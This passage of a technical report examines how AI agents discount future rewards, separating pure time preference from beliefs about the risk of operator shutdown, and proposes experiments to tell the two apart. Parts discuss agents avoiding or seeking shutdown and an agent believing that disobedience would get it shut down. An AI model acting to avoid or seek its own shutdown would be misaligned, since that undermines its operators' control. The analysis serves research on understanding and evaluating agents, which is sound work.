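The agent in the table grows more confident in its safety the longer it lasts. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a similar result for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, and initially considers simpler ones more likely. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations.

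AIXI's probabilities for its next observation may add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. For example, if AIXI assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the only two possible observations, it assigns a 10 per cent chance to dying and never observing anything again. They also prove that a value-maximising agent treats such a death exactly like entering a state where it earns zero reward forever.

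They then compare the true, risky environment with a safe twin, in which the agent makes the same kinds of observation in the same proportions but cannot die. Each time AIXI survives a step that might have killed it, its belief in the risky environment falls relative to its belief in the safe one. Suppose it starts with equal belief in the two and the true risk is 10 per cent per step. After it survives 20 steps, the odds of the risky environment against the safe one are 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so if these were the only two possibilities, its belief in the risky environment would be 11 per cent. In the long run its estimate of the risk goes to zero along the course it actually follows, whatever the true risk is, because only its own death could show that the environment is risky, and it cannot learn from that.

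This confidence can be badly wrong. Suppose an operator starts a million copies of the agent with α = 1 and b = 10, and the true hazard rate is 0.1 per step. About 120 copies will still be running after 90 steps, and every one of them will estimate the hazard at 0.01. Each has reasoned correctly from its prior and its observations, but an observer who knows how many copies have stopped can estimate the hazard more accurately. An agent's growing patience is therefore evidence of what it believes about its safety, but only weak evidence of how safe it is.

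AIXI learns only about risks it has taken. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it learns nothing about the cliff from surviving and can keep believing that jumping would kill it. An agent that has never disobeyed its operators could likewise expect to run indefinitely and still believe that disobedience would get it shut down.

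Martin and colleagues also found that an agent's attitude to death depends on where the zero of its reward scale lies. Death is worth 0, so an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are between 0 and 1, and seeks it if they are all negative. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the choices of a discounting agent that is certain to run forever, because it lowers the value of every plan equally. If the agent can stop, the same subtraction may turn it from avoiding shutdown into seeking it. The formula γ = β × s also depends on this zero point, because it assumes that being gone is worth 0. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would end its own run once it was capable enough to do so, but they concede that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way.

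### Risk over a whole life

So far, risk has reduced the weight on a later reward only by the chance of missing it. Yaari's model allows no further effect, because it adds up the utility of each period and averages the total over possible lifetimes. If D(t) is 1 and every step is equally good, an agent that follows this model is indifferent between 50 steps for certain and an even chance of 100 steps or none. In *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, Bommier (2006) calls this neutrality about length of life a strong assumption. In his 2007 paper, he replaces it with aversion to risk over whole lives and removes pure time preference from the model.

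Bommier values a life at φ(U), where U is the life's total utility with every moment counted equally. If φ flattens as U rises, the agent dislikes gambles between a very good life and a very bad one. It would rather have one good period and one bad period for certain, in either order, than an even chance of two good periods or two bad ones.

Let φ be the square root. An agent gets 10 units of utility in the first period and, if it survives, another 10 in the second. Its chance of surviving is 0.9, so its life is worth √10 or √20. A small extra benefit in the second period helps only in the long life. In the first period it helps in both, and it does more good in the short life, where the agent has less. The slope of the square root is √2 times as steep at 10 as at 20, so the weight on the later benefit relative to the earlier one is

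0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × √2) ≈ 0.864

An agent that didn't mind the risk would have a weight of exactly 0.9. If survival were certain, the weight would be 1 whatever the shape of φ, so the agent has no pure time preference. It takes benefits early as a kind of insurance against a life that is both short and poor. Bommier proves that the more strongly an agent dislikes this sort of risk, the more it discounts. Replacing the square root with a logarithm lowers the weight in the example to about 0.82.

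This undermines the simple formula γ = β × s. Dividing the observed factor of 0.864 by the known survival probability of 0.9 would give β = 0.96, crediting the agent with a preference for the present that it doesn't have. Bommier shows that, as long as the pattern of mortality stays fixed and death is always possible, his model can approximate any version of Yaari's model with a non-negative rate of pure time preference as closely as one likes. The two models make different predictions only when mortality varies, so tests that change the hazard are useful for telling them apart.

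In Yaari's model, raising the death rate at age 60 by one percentage point raises the discount rate at 60 by the same amount and does not change it at other ages. In Bommier's model, doubling the death rate at 60 doubles the discount rate at 60. It also lowers the discount rate at every earlier age if life is worth living, because someone who expects less from her later years loses less by dying young.

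Bommier illustrates the gap with American death rates. He supposes that 30-year-olds discounted at 4 per cent a year in 1937 and calculates how the rate at that age would have changed by 1960 as mortality fell. It drops by 0.25 percentage points in Yaari's model and by 1.74 and 1.93 points in two versions of Bommier's. After 1960 the death rate at 30 fell only slowly while life expectancy kept rising, and the discount rate in Bommier's model rises slightly. These calculations rest on assumed preferences, so they show how much the choice of model matters but not which model is right.

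Bommier cites two American studies as evidence. Lawrance found in 1991 that educated, wealthy and white people had lower discount rates, and Warner and Pleeter found a similar pattern in 2001 when servicemen chose between lump sums and pensions. The groups with lower discount rates also had lower mortality, but their discount rates differed by much more than their death rates. Bommier's model can explain this without the extra assumption that Yaari's needs. The support is weak, though, because these groups also differ in savings and access to credit, either of which could make waiting easier.

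Whether Bommier's mechanism applies to an artificial agent depends on the agent's goals. An agent that maximises expected total reward has a linear φ and gives a short run no more weight than its probability warrants. An agent that gets most of its value from the first few jobs it completes has a curved φ. It would hurry more than its chance of shutdown seems to justify, and would stop hurrying if it became certain to survive.

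### Risk in the rate or in the probabilities

In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Mintz-Woo (2019) gives two conditions under which a planner may use the discount rate to account for an event that would stop a policy from making a difference, as Stern did for extinction. The event must come from outside the planner's model, so that its probability doesn't depend on the policy. And once the event has happened, the outcome must be equally good or bad whichever policy the planner chose.

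Suppose policy A is worth 100 and policy B is worth 80, but there is a 10 per cent chance of an event after which both lead to an outcome worth X. The difference between them is

0.9 × (100 − 80) + 0.1 × (X − X) = 18

The planner can ignore X and multiply the ordinary outcomes by 0.9. If the cumulative chance of such events grows steadily with time, this amounts to a discount rate.

For climate policy, Mintz-Woo starts with Stern's 0.1 per cent a year for extinction. He adds 0.01 per cent for the chance that humanity leaves Earth and another 0.01 per cent for the chance that it stays but lives where the climate no longer affects it, such as under domes. The total is 0.12 per cent a year, and he calls the estimates tentative. A plague unrelated to the climate would not meet his conditions, even though it comes from outside the model, because climate policy may change the size of the population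 and so the number of people the plague could infect. Mintz-Woo accepts that no real event meets the conditions perfectly, and he offers the method only for simplified models.

Derek Parfit objected that a discount rate of this kind misstates our moral view, because it implies that remote harms are less important when we mean only that they are less likely. Mintz-Woo replies that something can have a lower present value and still have its full value in the future. A ticket that pays £10 if a coin lands heads is worth £5 now, but the prize itself is still worth £10.

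The philosopher John Broome would list the possible scenarios, give each a probability and a value, and calculate the expected value directly. This method makes the reason for discounting clear and can handle risks that differ between policies. Mintz-Woo agrees that this method would be ideal, but defends the discount rate on practical grounds. A planner who lists every scenario has to put a value on human extinction, while one who discounts needs to know only that extinction would be equally bad under either policy.

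Broome also objects that discounting makes values depend absurdly on when one lives. People before Caesar's wars would have discounted the World Wars so heavily that they judged the World Wars less terrible than Caesar's, though we know they were far worse. According to Mintz-Woo, these earlier people were uncertain whether their actions would affect such distant events, while we have no such uncertainty about the past. That uncertainty explains why they might have given the World Wars less weight in their decisions, but it gives them no reason to think the wars themselves less terrible. Parfit and Broome are therefore right that the probability should be kept separate from the value.

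An artificial agent that cannot affect its chance of shutdown can include that chance in a discount factor only if, by its own standards, all its options lead to equally good outcomes after shutdown. An agent that wants only reward for itself may meet this requirement, because it gets no reward after shutdown whichever option it chose. An agent that wants a bridge built does not, because it values a half-finished bridge more than an empty riverbank.

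A fixed discount factor does not adjust when the risk of shutdown changes. If an agent's factor was set to reflect that risk and its operators later guarantee that it will keep running, the agent will discount as before until someone changes the factor.

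## What training with a discount factor leaves in an agent

In reinforcement learning, developers often use a discount factor just to make learning faster or steadier, and they tune it much as they tune the size of each learning step. They may not intend it to express a preference for earlier rewards or a forecast about later ones. For example, the method in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) is meant to maximize the undiscounted sum of an agent's rewards, and it uses a discount factor only to make the estimates in training less noisy.

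### What the factor does during training

A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the total value of an endless stream of rewards finite, as it did for Koopmans. If the reward at each step is at most 1 unit, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 units at γ = 0.95. This number is also a rough measure of the agent's effective horizon, which is how many steps ahead it looks. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trains diffusion models, a kind of image generator, without discounting, because its runs are short and the reward comes at the end.

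Discounting also helps the agent's estimates settle. Many agents learn by estimating the total reward they will receive from each situation onwards. They revise each estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times their estimate for the next situation. At γ = 0.9, only 9 units of a 10-unit error in the next estimate pass into the revised one. With a known environment and repeated sweeps through all situations, an initial error of 10 units falls below 0.1 within 44 sweeps. At γ = 0.99 the same guarantee takes 459 sweeps, and at γ = 1 this argument gives no guarantee. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that a high discount factor spreads errors more strongly and can make learning unstable.

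Hyperbolic discounting causes a problem in endless tasks because the discount factor for a single step keeps rising towards 1. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, note that under the curve 1/(1 + t) this factor rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at the tenth. They cap it below 1 when a task has no end.

Another reason to discount is that distant rewards depend on many chance events, so estimates of them from limited experience vary widely. Giving these rewards less weight reduces the variation, but it also makes the agent undervalue later rewards that are real. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets the discount factor as a change to the environment that gives every action at least a 1 − γ chance of returning the system to a fixed state. This is mathematically similar to a chance of shutdown, although the real network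 has no such resets.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the evaluation factor, which sets how much later rewards count in the task, from the guidance factor, which the learning algorithm uses. They prove that lowering the guidance factor γ below the evaluation factor γₑ has the same effect on a common learning method as keeping γₑ and adding the penalty

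λV², with λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ)

where V is the value estimate. The equivalence also requires rescaling the rewards and the learning rate. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05. The penalty discourages large estimates, and statisticians use similar penalties to stop a model from fitting the noise in a small sample. In 1,000 randomly generated grid problems with an evaluation factor of 0.99, a lower guidance factor made the estimates more accurate when data were scarce. A developer could therefore use 0.9 for an agent with little data and 0.99 for one with plenty, while wanting the same thing from both.

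The best discount factor also depends on where the rewards are. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained a simple agent to collect 40 rewards from two clusters on a grid. The aim stayed the same, but an effective horizon of about 16 steps worked best when the clusters were tight, and about 32 steps worked best when the rewards were more scattered.

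### Reading the factor as a preference

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, made the main attempt to derive the factor from rational preference. The theory concerns preferences over prospects, each of which combines a starting situation with a complete plan for acting from then on. Four of its seven axioms are the standard conditions for ranking gambles by expected utility. A fifth makes the agent ignore any part of a plan that could never come into play, and a sixth makes it rank plans the same way before and after an action. The last requires that changing a plan only from some remote step onwards makes almost no difference to its value. From these axioms Pitis derives

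U = R + Γ × E[U′]

where U is the value of taking an action and then following a plan, R is the reward for the action, and E[U′] is the expected value of following the plan from the next situation. Γ plays the part of the discount factor, but it can vary with the situation and the action. It can even exceed 1 at some steps, provided that discounting prevails in the long run.

Pitis illustrates the need for a variable discount factor with a walker on a cliff who can jump from a higher path to a lower one but cannot climb back. In a simplified version, jumping from the high path now is worth 80, jumping after one more step is worth 70, and staying up forever is worth 50. If γ is 0.9, the first two values imply that each step along the high path earns a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Staying up forever would then be worth −20, not 50. A factor of 2/3 fits all three values, but the middle path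 may need a different factor.

The axioms do not require impatience, since a task that eventually ends can satisfy all seven with a factor of 1. Pitis also proves that when an optimal plan exists, a developer can choose any fixed factor from 0 to just below 1 and find rewards that make the same plan optimal. If two successive situations are each worth 10 units under the best plan, a reward of 1 with a factor of 0.9 gives the first its correct value, and so does a reward of 5 with a factor of 0.5. The factor alone is therefore weak evidence of how much the later situation matters, although changing it may change how inferior plans rank.

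The preferences in Pitis's theory belong to the agent's designer. The axioms describe what a designer can coherently want from an agent, and training may or may not produce an agent with the same preferences.

### The designer's reason and the agent's

Suppose a designer expects each of an agent's runs to have a 5 per cent chance of ending at every step once people start using it. She trains it in a simulator where runs never end and sets the discount factor to 0.95 to allow for the risk. If runs in the simulator also ended at that rate, she would count the risk twice, and the effective factor would be about 0.90.

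A designer may discount later rewards because she expects that the agent might not survive to collect them, but the agent need not share that reason. An agent doesn't normally observe its discount factor. The factor affects which actions training strengthens, and the result may be no more than a fixed disposition to take early rewards. If the agent's training runs never ended, it had no chance to learn about endings. An agent trained without discounting, in many settings where runs ended at different rates, could have learned from experience to estimate the hazard, the chance that a run will end at a given step.

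Suppose both agents are in a setting where nothing ends the run, and they are offered 1 unit now or 1.03 units at the next step. The agent with the fixed disposition values the later reward at about 0.98, so it takes the 1 unit, however long it has been running. If the other agent starts with an estimated hazard of 5 per cent, it also takes the 1 unit at first. But its estimate falls as it survives, and it waits once the estimate is below about 2.9 per cent.

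The designer's discounting was impure, because she was allowing for risk. But if the agent with the fixed disposition gives a guaranteed reward less weight only because it comes later, it has a pure time preference, whatever caused it. The discount factor used in training does not establish what the trained system prefers. Even a factor of 1, which means no discounting, does not guarantee patience. If the training runs often ended early, the agent would have earned more by hurrying, and it might keep the habit.

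Natural selection may have made animals impatient in a similar way. Alan Rogers, in 1994, and later Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson modelled how evolution could shape time preference. Suppose predators kill 5 per cent of a species every week. An animal that keeps passing up food for 3 per cent more next week will eat less on average, so selection favours animals that eat at once, even if they never estimate the danger. If some of their descendants reach an island without predators, they will keep eating at once until selection or experience changes them.

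Real animals probably discount less rigidly than an agent trained with one fixed discount factor. Samiei and colleagues cite evidence that different dopamine neurons track value over different timescales, and they built an agent that similarly learns values at several discount factors and adjusts the weight it gives to each. Over a sequence of three tasks it scored between 36 and 40 points out of 40, although in the last task the weights in five of the ten runs favoured factors that did worse when used alone. The researchers designed the agent to adapt to the pattern of rewards, and it does not estimate its chance of survival. An agent can therefore become more patient in a new setting without having estimated that it is more likely to survive there.

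### Preparing an agent for danger

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), Fedus, Gelada and colleagues used discounting to prepare agents for a hazard absent from their training. Their method relies on Sozou's link between an uncertain hazard and hyperbolic discounting. In their test environment, Pathworld, the agent chooses once among several paths. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i units at the end. The agent trained without a hazard and discounted a reward t steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + 0.05t). For the test, Fedus and colleagues removed the discounting and exposed the agent to a hazard whose rate they drew afresh for each run, with an average of 0.05 per step.

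The values the hyperbolic agent learned without the hazard closely matched the average rewards under the hazard. Their mean squared error was 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents that used a single exponential factor. An exponential agent with γ = 0.975 could choose the right path but misjudged the value of the others. For a 100-step path with a reward of 10 units, the hyperbolic formula gives about 1.67 units and the exponential one about 0.80. However, the hyperbolic agent's advantage depended on a fairly good forecast of the hazard. When the designers assumed half the true average hazard, its error rose to 0.814, higher than the best exponential agent's.

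The designers made the forecast, since the agent had never encountered the hazard and could not have estimated it. If the hazard never appeared, the agent would still value the 10-unit path at 1.67 units and choose a path that pays 4 or 5 units instead.

Fedus and colleagues also built a hyperbolic version of Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games, and it beat the original in 14 of 19 games. The agent learned values at many exponential discount factors and combined them to discount hyperbolically. The improvement probably came from learning to predict rewards over many horizons rather than from choosing hyperbolically, because a version that learned all the same values but chose exponentially did about as well.

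This hyperbolic agent restarts its discount curve at every step, so it may abandon its own plans. Moghimi and colleagues argue that its behaviour is therefore not guaranteed to be optimal for any fixed objective. Their own agent tracks elapsed time and applies the discount factor for the current step. It outscored the restarting version in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent over three training runs per game. It kept a considerable advantage even when the restarting version could also observe the time.

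The time-tracking agent grows more patient as a run continues, like an agent that learns from its own survival, but it follows a schedule that the designers fixed in advance. If a new danger appeared at step 50, the time-tracking agent would keep growing more patient, while an agent that estimated its hazard could respond to warning signs.

### Unintended haste

Discounting can also reward speed when the designers care only about success. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, study goals such as reaching a target without any collisions before a run ends. To maximise the probability of success, they give the agent a reward of 1 at the end of a successful run and nothing otherwise. If every run lasts H steps, discounting multiplies the value of every plan by γ^H and leaves their order unchanged. But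 developers often end a run as soon as the agent succeeds or fails. A success at step T is then worth γ^T, so the objective favours plans that succeed earlier, even if they are no more likely to succeed.

If success is worth 1 unit and γ = 0.99, a plan with an 80 per cent chance of success at step 10 is worth 0.72 units, while one with the same chance at step 50 is worth 0.48. A plan with a 60 per cent chance at step 10 is worth 0.54, so an agent that pursued this objective perfectly would accept the lower chance of success to finish 40 steps sooner. This follows mathematically from the training objective, but it does not show whether an agent would stay hasty in settings where finishing sooner brings no extra reward.

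Adalat and colleagues also calculate that a discount factor of about 0.9995 is enough to keep the gap between a plan's discounted value and its probability of success to 0.05 or less in runs of up to 100 steps. A factor of 1 removes the gap and is safe here because every run ends. Even then, the agent may learn to hurry, because succeeding after the time limit counts as failure.

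## What an agent's choices can reveal about its impatience

A researcher has to study a trained agent's choices to learn how impatient it is. Ordinary choices between sooner and later rewards reveal only γ, the product of the pure factor β and the survival probability s.

Agent P has β = 0.90 and expects to keep running, so its discounting is all pure time preference. Agent H has β = 0.99 and s = 10/11, because it estimates a chance of about 9 per cent at each step that its operators will shut it down. This hazard accounts for nearly all of its discounting. Since 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.90, both agents have γ = 0.90.

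A researcher could measure γ with a choice list, which *Time Preference* (Cheung, 2024) calls a standard method in economics. The researcher asks the agent to choose between 1 unit after ten steps, payable only if the agent is still running, and each of a series of smaller amounts now. Both agents wait when the immediate amount is 0.34 units and take it when it is 0.35, because they value the later unit at 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. Their answers also match at every other delay, so more questions would give a more precise estimate of γ but would not help to tell P from H.

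Economists call this a problem of identification. A quantity in a model is identified if enough data of a given kind would determine its value. Here the choices identify γ as 0.90, but not β, which could be anything from 0.90 to 1, with s equal to 0.90/β.

The way an agent's discount rate changes with delay sometimes narrows the range of possible pure rates. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, shows that the discount rate an observer sees at delay t is ρ + λ(t), the pure rate plus the hazard rate at that time. He proves that if an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and never wants to change its plans, its pure rate must be constant, while its hazard rate can vary over time in any way. Any change in such an agent's discount rate with delay must therefore come from the hazard. Suppose its discount rate is 10 per cent for the next step and levels off at 4 per cent for distant ones.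 A hazard rate can't be negative, so the pure rate is at most 4 per cent. P and H both discount at a steady 10.5 per cent, so the same reasoning shows only that their ρ is at most 10.5 per cent.

### When the rewards are unknown too

A researcher who uses a choice list sets the rewards, but one who watches an agent at work has to infer them. In that case, the agent's choices may be consistent with more than one value of γ.

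Suppose an agent can do some maintenance now, which lowers its utility by c units now and raises it by B units at the next step. Its choices are slightly random. The natural logarithm of the odds that it does the maintenance (the chance that it does divided by the chance that it doesn't) is γB − c, where γ is its discount factor. A researcher sees it do the maintenance 73 per cent of the time, so the logarithm is about 1. If B is 10, this behaviour fits a γ of 0.9 with a c of 8, but also a γ of 0.5 with a c of 4. Even a γ of 0 fits, if doing the maintenance immediately gives the agent 1 unit of utility instead of lowering it.

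The economist John Rust proved in 1994 that when an agent repeatedly picks from a short list of options, and each pick affects what it faces later, its choices alone do not identify its discount factor. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that a researcher must assume a discount factor, a distribution for the random part of the agent's choices, and the present and future utility of one reference option before the data can identify a unique set of utilities for the other options. A different discount factor would fit the data just as well with different utilities, so an agent that plans ahead can make the same choices as one that ignores the future.

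Magnac and Thesmar also assume that agents hold correct beliefs about what will happen next. That assumption would let a researcher take H's survival probability from shutdown records, but H may misjudge its chance of survival. If operators shut down one agent in a hundred at each step but H expects them to shut down one in eleven, dividing 0.90 by the true survival rate of 0.99 gives a β of 0.91 instead of the correct 0.99.

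The researcher can tell the agents apart by raising the benefit of maintenance to 12 units without changing its present cost. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 then does the maintenance 94 per cent of the time and the one with a factor of 0.5 does it 88 per cent of the time, while the one that ignores the future stays at 73 per cent. This comparison assumes that the present cost has not changed, an assumption economists call an exclusion restriction.

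*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) gives an example from American prescription drug insurance. Patients in one dataset paid 25 per cent of their drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who looks ahead may cut back as she approaches $2,510 late in the year, even though she still pays only 25 per cent, whereas one who ignores the future cuts back only after passing it.

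An exclusion restriction doesn't always identify a single discount factor. In a longer task, the future benefit includes everything that follows from the choice, so it also depends on the discount factor. A weak response may come from an agent that cares little about a large future difference or from one that cares a lot about a small difference. In one example with two options and three possible situations, Abbring and Daljord find that factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices exactly. They prove that only a finite number of factors fit once those very close to 1 are ruled out. In some problems, such as deciding when to stop an activity for good, only one fits. A further exclusion restriction can also eliminate false candidates, since the true factor has to satisfy every restriction. But these results depend on knowing how the random part of the agent's choices behaves. With almost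 no assumptions about it, any factor from 0 up to 1 fits.

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) extends the method to agents that discount by a constant factor each period and apply one extra discount to everything after the present. In the second of three periods, their choices reveal only the product of the two discounts. Choices in the first period supply another equation, which can separate the discounts because the extra one applies once while the constant factor applies again in every period. H's survival probability, however, multiplies β at every step, so adding periods does not separate survival probability from β. P and H would both do the more valuable maintenance 94 per cent of the time.

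### Inferring goals from behaviour

Computer scientists face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to work out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Schultheis and colleagues developed a version that also estimates the discount function, and tested it on two simulated problems. They interpret that function as the chance that a reward is still available. A researcher who read P's choices this way would wrongly conclude that P thinks it might lose the reward.

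Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what behaviour reveals about an agent's rewards when its discount function is known. Suppose a researcher knows that H has a discount factor of 0.9 and sees it do maintenance 73 per cent of the time. This behaviour is consistent with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 8, but also with a benefit of 20 and a cost of 17. If the operators then guarantee H's survival, its discount factor rises to 0.99. H will then do maintenance 87 per cent of the time if the first pair of values is correct, and 94 per cent if the second is.

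Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is nearly universal in tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. For any set of rewards, another set produces the same behaviour under the agent's present discount function but different behaviour under a new one. There are two exceptions: tasks in which the agent's actions don't affect where it ends up, and new discount functions that give the next step the same weight as the present function does. Even a researcher who knew H's β and s exactly could therefore be wrong about what H would do after a guarantee, and would have to try the guarantee to find out.

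If discounting isn't exponential, researchers also need to know how an agent deals with its own changes of mind. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise at the next step for a reward of −16, and receive a reward of 30 at the step after that. It weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), so at the start the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the agent has bought the membership, however, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. Three agents with these same rewards and this same discount function can therefore act differently. A "resolute" agent sticks to its plan and exercises, a "naive" one buys the membership but doesn't exercise, and a "sophisticated" one foresees that it wouldn't exercise and never buys the membership.

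An agent that has the same discount curve only because it is unsure of its hazard would also exercise. Surviving the first step raises the weight on the next one from 1/2 to 2/3, so exercising is worth −16 + 20 = 4. An agent that buys the membership and goes home must either discount for some other reason or have failed to learn from its survival.

### Tests that separate taste from risk

To separate β from s, a researcher has to change one while holding the other fixed. Survival is easier to change because the operators control it.

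Suppose the operators tell each agent that they have halved its chance of shutdown. H's estimate falls from 1/11 to 1/22 per step, its factor rises to 0.99 × 21/22 = 0.945, and it now values the unit due in ten steps at 0.568. P saw no risk to begin with and still values it at 0.349. The researcher doesn't need to know what risk H had in mind. If γ₁ is the factor before the change and γ₂ the factor afterwards, then

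2γ₂ − γ₁ = 2β(1 − p/2) − β(1 − p) = β

This gives 2 × 0.945 − 0.90 = 0.99 for H and 2 × 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.90 for P. The method is fairly accurate even for the two-period agent from Bommier's model, which has no pure time preference but dislikes risk over its whole life. Halving that agent's 10 per cent risk gives a β of 0.997, whereas dividing by its survival probability gave 0.96.

Incomplete belief causes a larger error. If H believes only half of the announced reduction, its factor rises to 0.9225 and the formula gives a β of 0.945.

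Guaranteeing survival produces a bigger contrast. P still values the later unit at 0.349, while H values it at 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. But if H thinks there is an even chance that the guarantee is worthless, it values the unit at 0.627, the average of 0.904 and 0.349. A researcher who assumed the guarantee was fully effective would estimate H's β at 0.954 and its pure rate at nearly 5 per cent per step, when the true rate is 1 per cent.

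An agent that discounts the future because it might be shut down may stay impatient after a guarantee that it will keep running, simply because it doesn't believe the guarantee. It would then look like an agent with pure time preference. Disbelief wouldn't make an agent with pure time preference more patient, so a sharp rise in patience after a guarantee is good evidence that the earlier discounting was impure, while the lack of a rise is weak evidence that it was pure. The rise doesn't necessarily show that the agent feared shutdown, because operators who promise to keep an agent running may also seem more likely to deliver the later reward.

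No guarantee is needed if the payoff doesn't require the agent to be running. Suppose P and H both want trees planted in a park, and the operators promise to plant one in ten steps' time whether or not the agent is still running. P values the promise at 0.349 and H at 0.904. H would value it at only 0.349 if the tree would be planted only with H still running. Dividing 0.349 by 0.904 gives H's own estimate of its chance of lasting ten steps, which is 0.386, while the same division for P gives 1.

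This works only for world-directed goals, which concern how the world goes whether or not the agent is there. If H wants only points credited to itself while it is running, points credited after shutdown are worth nothing to it, so it values the supposedly independent payoff at 0.349, just as P does. The researcher can check for this by asking what the agent would give up now for a payoff that arrives just after a shutdown that is sure to happen. An agent that cares only about what happens to itself would give up nothing. A world-directed agent could still mislead the researcher if it suspected that the operators would break their promise once it was no longer there to check.

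Another approach is to watch whether an agent grows more patient as it survives. This can reveal only a hazard that the agent is unsure of. H already knows its hazard, so after 50 steps it still values a unit ten steps away at 0.349. Growing patience also doesn't prove that an agent is learning about its hazard, since the agent that Moghimi and colleagues built becomes more patient on a fixed schedule. Comparing agents that have run for equally long but have seen different evidence of danger would be more informative, because agents on the same fixed schedule would be equally patient.

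### A factorial design

In a factorial design, a researcher tests every combination of several conditions instead of changing one at a time. The design below is original to this report, not a published experiment. It varies the delay before a reward, the shutdown risk the operators state, and the reliability of payment.

Let w(t) be the value now of one unit due in t steps, payable only if the agent is running. Let λ be the stated hazard rate, which is −ln(1 − p) for a stated chance p of shutdown per step. When payment is certain and the agent has no other risk in mind,

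−ln w(t)/t = ρ + κλ

The left side is the agent's average discount rate per step. On the right, κ measures how much the agent takes the stated risk into account. It is 1 if the agent takes the stated risk at face value and 0 if the agent ignores it. The researcher plots the discount rate against λ and fits a straight line. The slope is κ, and the intercept is the discount rate when the stated risk is zero.

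If P and H believe whatever the operators tell them, a unit due in ten steps gives these results:

| Stated chance of shutdown per step | λ | Value to P | P's discount rate | Value to H | H's discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.105 | 0.904 | 0.010 |
| 1/22 | 0.047 | 0.219 | 0.152 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| 1/11 | 0.095 | 0.134 | 0.201 | 0.349 | 0.105 |

Both lines have a slope of 1. Their intercepts, 0.105 for P and 0.010 for H, are the two pure rates.

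In practice the intercept is only an upper bound on ρ, because an agent may have risks in mind that nobody has mentioned. Suppose H ignores every stated hazard rate and still expects shutdown with probability 1/11. Its line is flat at 0.105, like that of a P that ignores every stated rate. If H settles halfway between its own estimate of the hazard rate and the stated one, κ is 0.5 and the intercept is 0.058. When κ is close to 0, the design does no better than an ordinary choice list. The intercept is more informative when κ is close to 1, although the agent may still fear something other than shutdown.

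Varying the delay helps expose doubts about payment. Suppose H's survival is guaranteed, but H thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the operators will never pay, whatever the delay. This doubt multiplies the value of every promised reward by 0.9. Over a ten-step delay, it adds only about 0.011 to H's discount rate, for a total of 0.021. Over a single step, it adds 0.105, which makes H look even more impatient than P.

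Cheung warns that doubts about whether a reward will arrive distort results most when the sooner reward is immediate. One remedy is to delay both rewards. If the operators promise H either a smaller amount at step 1 or a full unit at step 11, H doubts both promises equally, so the doubt doesn't affect which one it chooses.

The operators can also tell the agent that the reward may disappear while it waits, for example with a 1/11 chance at each step. If the agent believes what it is told about this risk and the risk of shutdown, and benefits from a reward only while it is running, it should respond to both risks in the same way when they are equal. If it responds to the risk of losing the reward but not to the risk of shutdown, either it doesn't believe the stated risk of shutdown or it doesn't need to be running to benefit.

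The results will also be distorted if each extra unit is worth less to the agent than the last. Suppose x units are worth √x to P. It will then give up at most 0.122 units now for one unit in ten steps, and a researcher who assumed that value is proportional to quantity would estimate its discount factor at 0.81. The same mistake would double both the slope and the intercept of its line. Cheung reports that economists who correct for this in people disagree about how much it matters. Measured discount rates fall substantially when they estimate the value of extra money from choices between gambles, but estimates from choices over time suggest that hardly any correction is necessary.

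The researcher can avoid the problem by offering a chance of a full unit now instead of a smaller amount for certain. If P judges gambles by their expected utility, it should be indifferent between one unit in ten steps and a 34.9 per cent chance of one unit now, whatever half a unit is worth to it.

An agent's attitude to risk can also be mistaken for patience. Moghimi and colleagues calculate which of six rewards on a grid an agent should head for if its discount factor is 0.8 per step. An agent that maximises the expected reward chooses an even chance of 70 units or nothing, four moves away. One that dislikes risk chooses an even chance of 40 or 10 units, six moves away, and one that dislikes it more strongly chooses a certain 20 units, eight moves away. A researcher who assumed all three agents were indifferent to risk would conclude that the last was the most patient.

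### Risk and trust in human experiments

Experiments on people show how much stated risk can change apparent impatience. Keren and Roelofsma offered people sums in florins and varied both the dates and the chance of payment. They offered some groups the same two sums after 26 and 30 weeks. The figures are the share of each group that chose the smaller, sooner sum.

| Chance of payment | Now or in 4 weeks | In 26 or 30 weeks |
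|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | 54% | 25% |
| 50% | 39% | 33% |

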